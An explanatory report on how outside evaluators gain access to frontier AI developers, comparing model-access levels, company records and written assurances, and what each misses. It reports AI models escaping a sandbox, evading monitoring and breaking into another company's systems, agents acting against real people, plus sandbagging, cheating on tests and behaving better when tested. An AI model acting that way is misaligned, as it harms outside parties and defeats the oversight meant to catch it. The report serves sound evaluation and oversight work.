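# How external evaluators get access to frontier AI developers, and what they can miss

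## Who examines frontier AI developers and what access consists of

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds AI models at or close to the limit of what the technology can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best in existence, and a company as a developer if it trains such models from scratch or significantly extends what an existing one can do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the usual examples. A company that only builds a product on someone else's model is not a frontier developer.

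Frontier AI developers test their own models and usually publish some of the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its behaviour and risks. But the people who know most about a model work for the company that profits from releasing it, while people with no stake in the release usually cannot see enough to judge. External evaluators exist to provide assessments that are both informed and independent. They are people or organisations outside the developer, private or governmental, that assess its models or its safety practices, meaning what the company actually does to manage risk. However, most of the non-public evidence they use reaches them through the developer.

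### The evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a private nonprofit that studies AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies or gifts from employees of frontier developers, but it does accept a significant amount of free model use from companies it has assessed. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

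Transluce, also a nonprofit, mostly builds software that monitors agents and probes their behaviour. Both developers and governments have used its tools. SecureBio, a nonprofit with a narrower focus, works on biosecurity. In October 2026 it was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one of Anthropic's risk reports, according to Reuters reporting in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

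Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, meaning that they pursue a hidden goal while appearing to follow instructions. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. It also said that a separate team would build monitoring products. It now has less in common with the nonprofits and more with commercial firms such as Irregular, another specialised evaluator, and Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture.

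The main government evaluators are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, when it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Brundage and colleagues credit the two institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before launch, but they doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do this work at scale.

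UK AISI wrote in 2024 that an independent evaluation gives a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and that the science of evaluation was too young for anyone to certify a system as safe.

The evaluators differ considerably in who funds them, but they generally depend on the developer's goodwill for access, even when their funding is independent.

### Model, policy and practice

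An evaluator's report can describe what a model can do, what the developer has committed to in writing, or what its staff do day to day. Readers often fail to distinguish these, which causes much of the confusion about external evaluation.

An incident from July 2026 shows why testing a model's capabilities can't replace examining the developer's safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how models under internal testing at OpenAI exploited a flaw in their sandbox (the closed computing environment that was supposed to contain them), evaded the company's monitoring and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an outside evaluator had tested those models a week earlier and correctly reported that they were very good at hacking, the report would not have shown whether the sandbox was sound,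 whether the monitors would raise an alarm, or whether anyone was on duty to respond.

Apollo Research has made a stronger claim about the same incident: no test of the final checkpoint (a version of the model saved at a particular point in training) could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest here, since it hopes to carry out the kind of evaluation it was arguing for, but it is right that a test of the finished model comes too late for an accident that happens during development.

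The inference fails in the reassuring direction too. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model with worrying raw abilities may pose little risk if the controls around it are strong. Their general name for the mistake is an "abstraction error": drawing a conclusion about a whole company from an accurate finding about one part of it. They describe several ways to make it:

- An evaluator examines the flagship product while a riskier internal model runs elsewhere in the company.
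- The company changes the configuration after the test, say by adding a tool or loosening a filter.
- Components that are each safe become unsafe in combination.
- The public interface is well defended, but the place where the company stores the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) is not.

In each case the finding is true, but a reader would be wrong to treat it as a judgment of the company.

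Developers' written policies don't fully show what they do in practice. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, commits it to working with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's equivalents use the phrase "as appropriate". An evaluator can't tell from this wording how often a company judged an outside evaluation feasible or appropriate, or who decided. To find out, the evaluator needs decision records or access to the people who made the decisions.

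### Access to a model

The standard terms for model access come from software and security testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapted them for AI and added "outside-the-box" for information related to the model but not part of it. The table follows the paper's definitions.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
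| Black-box | Sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs | Standard test sets; hand-written attempts to provoke bad behaviour |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | The whole model: weights, activations (the internal signals as it runs), gradients (how its output shifts as its numbers change), and the ability to train it further | Stronger automated attacks; study of the model's internal mechanisms; further training to uncover dormant abilities |
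| Outside-the-box | Source code, training data, documentation, the developer's own test results | Checks on the data and methods; tests aimed at known weak points |

Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights. This addresses the obvious commercial objection to white-box access, that the weights could be stolen.

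*From Transparency to Accountability and Back (2024)* treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit. An evaluator with this access can easily query an AI system many times without any theory of how it works inside, and the answers are concrete evidence about that particular system. Casper and colleagues do not dispute that this is useful, but they object that the space of possible inputs is far too large to search, so rare failures are missed, and that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The two positions are largely compatible, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

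*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* goes too far, though, when it describes black-box results as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have updated models in the middle of an evaluation and substituted weaker versions without notice when their servers were overloaded, so the results reflect only the versions that were running at the time.

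The labels are also less settled than the table suggests. A model's chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer, which ordinary users often cannot see. Brundage and colleagues class access to it as grey-box, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) allows it under black-box. Casper and colleagues class the ability to train a model further as white-box, while Brundage and colleagues class it as outside-the-box. A report that mentions "black-box access" therefore leaves open whether the evaluator could read the model's reasoning, so it helps to look for the list of what the developer provided.

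Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues distinguish depth of access to the model from the information about the model and the time that an evaluator also needs. An evaluator with full white-box access and four days may learn less than one who can only query the model but has good documentation and a month.

### Access to a company

None of the types of model access gives an evaluator much information about a developer's practices. Even outside-the-box access can consist only of documents. For work inside a developer, Charnock, Williams and colleagues sort the evidence into three channels.

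Infrastructure means the company's live systems, including the monitors for its internal agents, its sandboxes and its unreleased models. An evaluator with this access can test whether a monitor detects attempts to evade it. These tests can set off false alarms or disrupt real work, which is one reason developers limit them.

Personnel access includes interviewing staff, sitting in on meetings, reading internal message channels such as Slack, and having an engineer demonstrate a process step by step. Staff know things that nobody wrote down, but they may hold back in front of an evaluator or move a sensitive discussion somewhere the evaluator has no access.

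Documentation includes incident reports, logs of what internal agents did, and board minutes. An evaluator can use these records to check the developer's claims and decide what to investigate further, but can see only records that someone created and agreed to share.

The channels are most useful when checked against each other. For example, a written procedure might require staff to review every serious alert within a day. An interview with the person on call might reveal that alerts pile up over weekends, and the alert queue itself would show how many and for how long. An evaluator with only one of the three could get quite a wrong picture. As of October 2026, only a handful of engagements had given outsiders anything like this combination.

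Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of access, including records of how a company allocates its computing power, signed statements by management, correspondence with outside critics, and casual conversation with employees.

### Where the developer's choices come in

Developers offer most of this access voluntarily, on terms they have negotiated. Law has begun to require it in some cases. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires the companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

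Where access is voluntary, the developer can shape what outsiders learn at nearly every stage. It chooses whom to admit and what to show them. NDTV reports that experts are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers. Most outside tests so far have used checkpoints that the developer served through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model remotely. Evaluators working this way can't see the other models inside the company. If the work includes interviews, the company usually decides which staff are available.

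The developer also decides how long evaluators have access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The contract may also govern what the evaluator can publish, a worry that CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* attributed to researchers and evaluators in October 2026.

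All of this can do damage even when everyone acts in good faith. The damage comes from a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the evidence an evaluator sees was chosen in a way related to what it shows.

Suppose a company has twenty teams that use AI agents. The monitoring system catches 95% of harmful actions in five of them and 50% in the other fifteen, so the average across all twenty is about 61%. An evaluator asks for volunteers. Teams with good monitoring are glad to take part, so four of those five volunteer, along with three of the other fifteen. The evaluator measures all seven teams accurately and gets an average of about 76%.

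The error arose even though nobody lied and every measurement was correct. A larger sample would not remove it. With two hundred teams volunteering at the same rates, the result would still be 76%. The expected error is roughly the covariance (a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together) between a team's chance of volunteering and its catch rate, divided by the average chance of volunteering, which does not depend on sample size. If the evaluator had chosen seven teams at random, the result might have been too high or too low, but it would not have been biased in the company's favor.

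Evaluators rarely know the volunteering rates in real cases, so they can suspect this kind of distortion but can't correct for it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues see the risk in one-off assessments at the developer's discretion, since a company may be more willing to invite reviewers when it expects a good result. The same distortion can occur across the industry if only confident developers grant access, because the published assessments will then cover only those developers.

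Selection can also work against a company. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated OpenAI in the summer of 2026 because of the Hugging Face break-in, and an investigation prompted by a failure will find failures. Its findings may be accurate about the incident but a poor guide to how often the company's controls work.

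## Tests of models supplied by the developer

External evaluators have mostly tested models that a developer agreed to share with them, usually shortly before release. These tests can show fairly well whether a particular model can do a particular dangerous thing, but how well depends heavily on what the developer provides.

### How a pre-release test works

First, the developer picks a checkpoint. This may not be the version the public will get, because the developer can keep adjusting the model while the evaluator works. The developer then opens an API to the checkpoint and decides which form of the model to serve. It might have safety filters running, or it might be a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The developer also sets the testing dates and limits how many requests the evaluator can send.

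The evaluator then tries to get the model to perform as well as it can at the dangerous task, a process called elicitation. A model may fail to break into a server because the prompt was clumsy or because it had no way to run code. TIME reported in March 2024 that METR's researchers look for the prompts that produce the best performance, give the model useful tools, and train it further on component skills such as searching through many files. Evaluators also write scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools and lets it work through a task in many steps.

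Finally, the evaluator or the developer compares the result with a threshold, the level of ability at which they would consider the model dangerous. If a model given every advantage still falls far short of the threshold, ordinary users probably can't get it there either. AI Lab Watch, a blog about developers' safety practices, argued in 2024 that the evaluator therefore needs deeper access than users will have. Assessing what could happen if someone stole the weights requires very deep access, since a thief could remove the safeguards and retrain the model.

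The limit on requests makes it harder to rule out low success rates. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 50 attempts without a success, an evaluator can rule out success rates above about 6% with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 attempts, and a single attempt at a long task can be expensive. These bounds apply only to the prompts and tools that the evaluator tried.

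### The first tests and what they lacked

Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop these tests. It was first called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, until it became independent in December 2023. It tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. According to METR's archive, the first public update on that work came out on 17 March 2023.

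ARC Evals mainly tested whether a model could keep itself going without human help. In the organisation's fuller report, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) called this ability "autonomous replication and adaptation", which involves acquiring resources, copying itself and adapting to new challenges. They built four simple agents by combining language models with tools. ARC Evals concluded that casual users of the versions it tested were very unlikely to get them close to this ability without fine-tuning (training a model further on selected examples).

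However, ARC did not have access to the final version of GPT-4 before its release. OpenAI acknowledged in the model's system card that ARC had worked with several early versions and could not fine-tune them. The final version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgment would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

ARC Evals later compared an early version with the launch version, which completed three more tasks. The early test had therefore understated what the released model could do. The reassuring conclusion still held, but the same gap could have changed it for a model closer to the threshold.

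METR later said that people should not think of it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and said it had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would inform release decisions, and METR said it also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

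The pilots didn't immediately lead to regular testing. AI Lab Watch reported in 2024 that METR seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were doing nothing comparable with other evaluators. The only recent exception it found was Google DeepMind, which had shared two Gemini models with outside groups, apparently including UK AISI. Both models had been safety-trained, and the evaluators could not fine-tune them. The blog relied on public information, so it could have missed confidential tests.

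Several companies pointed instead to external red-teaming, in which outside experts try to provoke bad behaviour. AI Lab Watch did not accept this as a substitute. It roughly estimated that a red-teamer might spend ten hours on open-ended attempts, while a specialist evaluator brings a set of tests that took about 10,000 hours to develop.

More access would not have solved every problem at that stage. METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME that "the evals are not ready". By the end of 2024, though, UK AISI and its US counterpart had published results from joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

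### How limited access hides dangerous abilities

A false negative occurs when a test misses a dangerous ability that the model has. Much of Casper and colleagues' case against relying on black-box access rests on this problem. A test can prove that a model can fail by drawing out one harmful answer, but it cannot rule out failure, even after a long run of harmless answers.

White-box access gives the evaluator other kinds of evidence. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. Suppose an evaluator worries that a model changes its answers when a user mentions being conservative or liberal. An evaluator with black-box access can only collect examples and look for slanted answers. White-box access also lets the evaluator check whether a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, can tell from the model's activations which kind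 of user it is talking to. If the classifier can't, that is some evidence that the model isn't using this information. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the classifier may be too weak, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

With white-box access, evaluators can also use a model's gradients to search automatically for inputs that make it fail. These searches often find strings of gibberish that no human tester would think of. Evaluators who don't have a closed model's weights can run the searches on open models and try the results on the closed one, which is how several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found. But this method can miss weaknesses specific to the closed model.

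Safety filters can also cause false negatives. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task 60% of the time when it receives the request, but a filter blocks 95% of requests, so the evaluator measures a success rate of 3%. If the threshold is 20%, the model looks safe, yet anyone who gets around the filter has a model that succeeds 60% of the time. An evaluator with only black-box access to the combined system can't separate the model's success rate from the filter's block rate. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, UK AISI has switched off developers' cyber filters to measure maximum ability. Those results are less useful for judging what an ordinary customer could do, so an evaluator needs to test with the filters both on and off.

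Even with the filters removed, a model's safety training can hide what it is able to do. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid that training. An evaluator who can't fine-tune may therefore mistake a trained refusal for a lack of ability.

Access to the chain of thought can help evaluators tell whether a model didn't know an answer or decided not to give it. A wrong answer to a question about viruses looks the same in both cases, but the model's reasoning may show which it was. This matters more if models behave differently when they recognise a test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that Apollo raised this concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent can also learn a lot about where it is running. In a UK AISI experiment in April 2026, an agent inside a sandbox worked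 out the institute's name and inferred the identity of a human operator, though the experiment didn't show a model hiding its abilities.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests but rarely have time to build new ones, adapt their scaffolding or repeat failed runs. Small computing budgets can also limit what tests reveal. UK AISI found in 2026 that giving agents more computing power changed both the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast the frontier appeared to be moving. It warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

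Tests can also overstate a model's capabilities, for example when evaluators don't notice that it cheated. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. More time and information help evaluators avoid this error too, by letting them inspect and repeat the runs.

### The access levels proposed for the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but it doesn't specify what that means for a given model. Under the Code, "appropriate" may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed an access level (AL) to match each of these terms.

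| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Black-box API, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, filters on or off | The model's standing instructions and tools; topics in its training data; the developer's assertions about internal tests; details of its safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "state of the art" | AL1 plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, filter responses | AL1 plus internal test methods and non-public settings for tools and data | At least 20 business days |
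| AL3, "more innovative" | AL2 plus activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards goals the evaluator defines, direct access to filters | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, scaffolding design, filter thresholds, rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates or low-risk models and AL2 for significant jumps in capability. AL3 might suit a step change in capability, or a model whose release depends on the result. A company can mix levels, but more of one kind of access doesn't necessarily make up for less of another. An evaluator who has the full training data but can only send the model questions may still miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour.

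Even AL1, the lowest level, specifies 20 business days of access, far more than the week or so outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4. The paper found no case of a frontier developer giving evaluators more than 20 business days, and no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. At the time, AL3 was a proposal with no working example.

The time column also does little to distinguish the levels. The paper says that AL1 leaves too little time to rerun tests or design new ones, but gives it the same minimum as AL2, where evaluators supposedly can do both. A longer window has a drawback besides delay, because the developer may change the model so much in those four weeks that the results no longer apply to the version it releases.

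The researchers matched these levels to the Code using their own interpretation of it. They acknowledge that others could read it differently, and that they relied only on public information about current access.

### What government institutes receive

UK AISI and CAISI have had some of the deepest publicly described access to frontier models. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (2025) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. In September 2025, both companies published their own accounts of this voluntary work with the two institutes. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, the institutes received several versions of the companies' safety classifiers, the classifiers' scores, the design of the safeguards and records of known vulnerabilities. Much of this access falls under AL2.

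Access to new models has been less certain. In April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But in September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access first. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

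Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until US authorities had tested them. The stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). In ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, a senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet only weeks earlier, UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The US may have already finished its own review of Astra, or the policy may have been less consistent than the official suggested.

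The UK regained access in October. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, still warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

These arrangements remained voluntary, and a foreign government had shown that it could interrupt them even when the developer might have been willing to continue. Outsiders also can't easily tell which models the institute didn't get. When a member of the UK Parliament asked in January 2026 which companies had given the institute access before release, the government replied that it did not give a running commentary (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

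### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving access. An evaluator can use word probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. An evaluator's notes on how to defeat a safety filter could help criminals, and a helpful-only model could assist with a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may also accidentally pass trade secrets between them.

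Supporting an evaluation takes staff time. Anthropic said working with METR required "significant science and engineering support". AI Lab Watch accepted that deep access might be hard to provide, but couldn't see why it would be hard to serve a model without its filters through an API.

Casper and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the security risks. Evaluators could develop their tests on a mock model, then submit them for the developer to run on the real one. They could also work in a secure room on the developer's premises, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites. Contracts could impose the same confidentiality duties that financial auditors accept. Casper and colleagues also point out that rival companies regularly recruit each other's researchers, so employees may leak more trade secrets than auditors would.

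Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues also suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything an evaluator opens, and a staff member to coordinate the work. All three are ordinary practice in other industries. Some newer technical solutions are less ready. Secure enclaves, for example, are protected computing environments that can keep each side's secrets from the other, but they still require everyone involved to be online at once.

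These measures mainly protect information. An NDA does nothing to stop a model from acting against people and systems outside a test, as happened in 2026. UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (compromising software that other people rely on). eWeek reported that a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a flaw in an outside service. Developers can reasonably ask evaluators to show that their sandboxes are secure before handing over a highly capable model with its filters off, though the July incident at OpenAI showed that developers have the same problem.

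### Whether deeper model access would be enough

If developers accepted these safeguards, an evaluator might get the weights, full documentation and several months to work. For a weak model, that could be nearly enough to assess its risk. If a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack even with expert help, that risk depends much less on whether the company's monitors work. In 2024, UK AISI published a template for this kind of "inability" argument, meant to show that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities.

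But the argument stops working once the model has the ability. In spring 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks. For a model like that, much of the remaining safety case depends on what the company does with it. Evaluators can't tell from the weights how many copies the company's engineers are running, what those copies have permission to do, or whether a bad test result would delay a release. METR could have had perfect access to GPT-4 in 2023 and still had no formal role in the decision to release it.

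Deeper access helps evaluators test safeguards, since an evaluator who can inspect a filter directly can measure how many attacks it stops. In July 2026, UK AISI described early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of frontier companies. This is much closer to testing a safety practice, but it covers only part of one. For example, a monitor might catch 90% of staged sabotage attempts, but the company might leave it switched off for half of its agents.

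Evaluators are also starting to see models earlier. METR has tested internal models at four companies, and OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 provide for access to checkpoints. This should help evaluators find dangerous abilities before a model is finished. But to find out which agents the monitor covers and what staff do when it raises an alarm, they still need to see the company's records or talk to the people who run the system.

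## Company documents, questionnaires and written assurances

The easiest way for an evaluator to learn what happens inside a company is to ask it for internal documents, send it a questionnaire, or request an attestation, which is a formal statement by the developer that a specified fact is true. The answers can cover things that no test of a model would reveal, such as how the company trained it. But they come from the organisation being assessed, so the evaluator has to work out how a wrong answer would affect its conclusions.

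### The assurance checklist for GPT-5

METR introduced what it called an "assurance checklist" when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 over three weeks in the summer of 2025. According to OpenAI's system card, the model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two and a quarter hours. A monitoring program also checked the model's reasoning in 789 test runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). METR tentatively concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to sabotage AI development, or to copy itself and keep running outside human control.

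The tests alone couldn't support that conclusion. GPT-5 sometimes recognised a test, and METR had taken no rigorous measures against sandbagging. It argued instead that fooling the tests without detection would require an unlikely jump in what the model could do or in how well it could hide its reasoning. To judge whether such a jump had happened, it relied partly on background information from OpenAI. The system card groups this into three assumptions, with examples of what OpenAI asserted:

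- **Training gave the model no incentive to mislead the evaluation.** OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought.
- **There was no reason to expect a large jump in the model's ability to sandbag or sabotage research.** OpenAI said the measured abilities fitted the trend for the amount of computing power used in training, and that it had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume.
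- **OpenAI's researchers had seen nothing that contradicted METR's results.** OpenAI said it also knew of no internal tools or prompting techniques that would drastically improve the model's performance.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. But readers can't check exactly what OpenAI confirmed. Lucas Sato, commenting for METR, said METR had removed the checklist's specific language from the public report, and that none of the redactions affected its conclusions.

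METR did publish a similar checklist that it sent to Anthropic soon afterwards. It lists ten assumptions, and Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. Several concern the chain of thought, such as whether training had penalised the model for reasoning openly about deception.

That answer can greatly change what an evaluator concludes from clean reasoning. Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator starts with a 5% suspicion that a model is sandbagging, and that reasoning looks clean 95% of the time in an honest model but only 10% of the time in a sandbagging one. After reading clean reasoning, the evaluator can lower its suspicion to about 0.6%. But if training has taught the model to hide incriminating thoughts, a sandbagging model might look clean 90% of the time, and clean reasoning would lower the suspicion only to 4.7%. The text is the same in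 both cases, so the evaluator needs the developer to say which calculation applies.

Some of the published items also cover only what the company knows. Anthropic had to confirm, for instance, that there were "no known reasons" to think the model's test performance was particularly misleading. A company that had never looked for such reasons could truthfully confirm this. The item on sandbagging is better designed because the developer must confirm both that nobody observed the behaviour during training and that the company ran monitoring that should have detected it.

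### How follow-up questions corrected an answer

In August 2025, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of a report in which the company argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means misaligned actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's task was to criticise that argument, which is narrower than building an assessment from scratch.

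METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the other material METR received, including a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the internal evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy. The redactions in the public version covered technical matters such as how Anthropic filters its training data and how its models differ between generations. METR could read the redacted text and thought the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic marked each redaction so readers could see where text was missing.

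METR then asked for more detail about five subjects:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors
- a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model
- how Anthropic calculated the growth in effective computing power between models
- how far training could have affected the chain of thought
- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it

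Anthropic had indicated on the checklist that training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR said afterwards that its questions had helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunication about how the company's training methods might make the chain of thought harder to monitor.

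The correction affected the substance of the review. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR objected that a model might pursue a misaligned goal without ever stating it, especially if training had discouraged it from doing so. This became one of three significant disagreements in the final review. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable.

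Other answers were harder to check. METR couldn't directly verify the computing estimates, and on whistleblowing it had Anthropic's statement that the company had received no relevant reports. METR conducted only one staff interview to verify the checklist answers. It acknowledged that it had taken many claims on trust and that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

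The review changed as Anthropic revised its report. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3. Some of that drop came from real improvements to the report, but a reader who sees only the final review can't tell what the company had to fix. METR addressed this in its next two reviews by publishing its assessments of both the original and the revised reports.

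### Private answers about Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic shared a new sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the revised version from March. The reviewers read the five passages that Anthropic had redacted and asked more than two dozen questions. They found the redactions broadly reasonable, although they thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little harm to itself.

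METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about the tests used to look for misaligned goals, because Opus 4.6 might recognise artificial scenarios and behave better in them. METR also knew of some less serious misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and took this as a sign that there could be more. Its other major objection was that Anthropic offered very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do.

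Some of the private answers reassured METR. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for tasks that might reward a model for seeking power, and METR had a significant concern about the evidence from the scan. In correspondence, Anthropic disclosed more of the results, including that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments and that people had done a basic check of those. METR then downgraded the concern to minor.

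Another of Anthropic's answers concerned a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, on which Opus 4.6 had scored worryingly well. Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This slightly reduced METR's worry about the model but slightly increased its expectation that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

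METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### The survey of sixteen employees

The May 2026 review dealt with a different danger, that a model could speed up progress in a hazardous field by automating research and development (R&D). Opus 4.6 was too good for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. It reported that none of them thought the model met the company's threshold. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

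Five of the sixteen had originally given more worrying answers. Three said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

In its March review, METR repeated the incorrect claim that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. For the May review, Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and details of the follow-ups, and said that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted that person as a "no" because they were "clearly answering something different". METR (2026) listed the miscount as a significant issue in its original review. In fact, fifteen people thought the chance was below 50%, and one had not answered.

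The survey would have been weak evidence even if the count had been correct. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Fifteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as fifteen who put it at 1%. The wording also pointed towards the answer Anthropic needed, because the table containing the key question asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.

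The follow-ups could add to the bias, because Anthropic would discover when an employee had misread the question and given an alarming answer, but nobody would check for misreadings behind reassuring answers. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, but it had received only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a risky field of research. Public use can't provide this reassurance for a model that a company uses internally but has not released.

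### Other reviewers of Anthropic's reports

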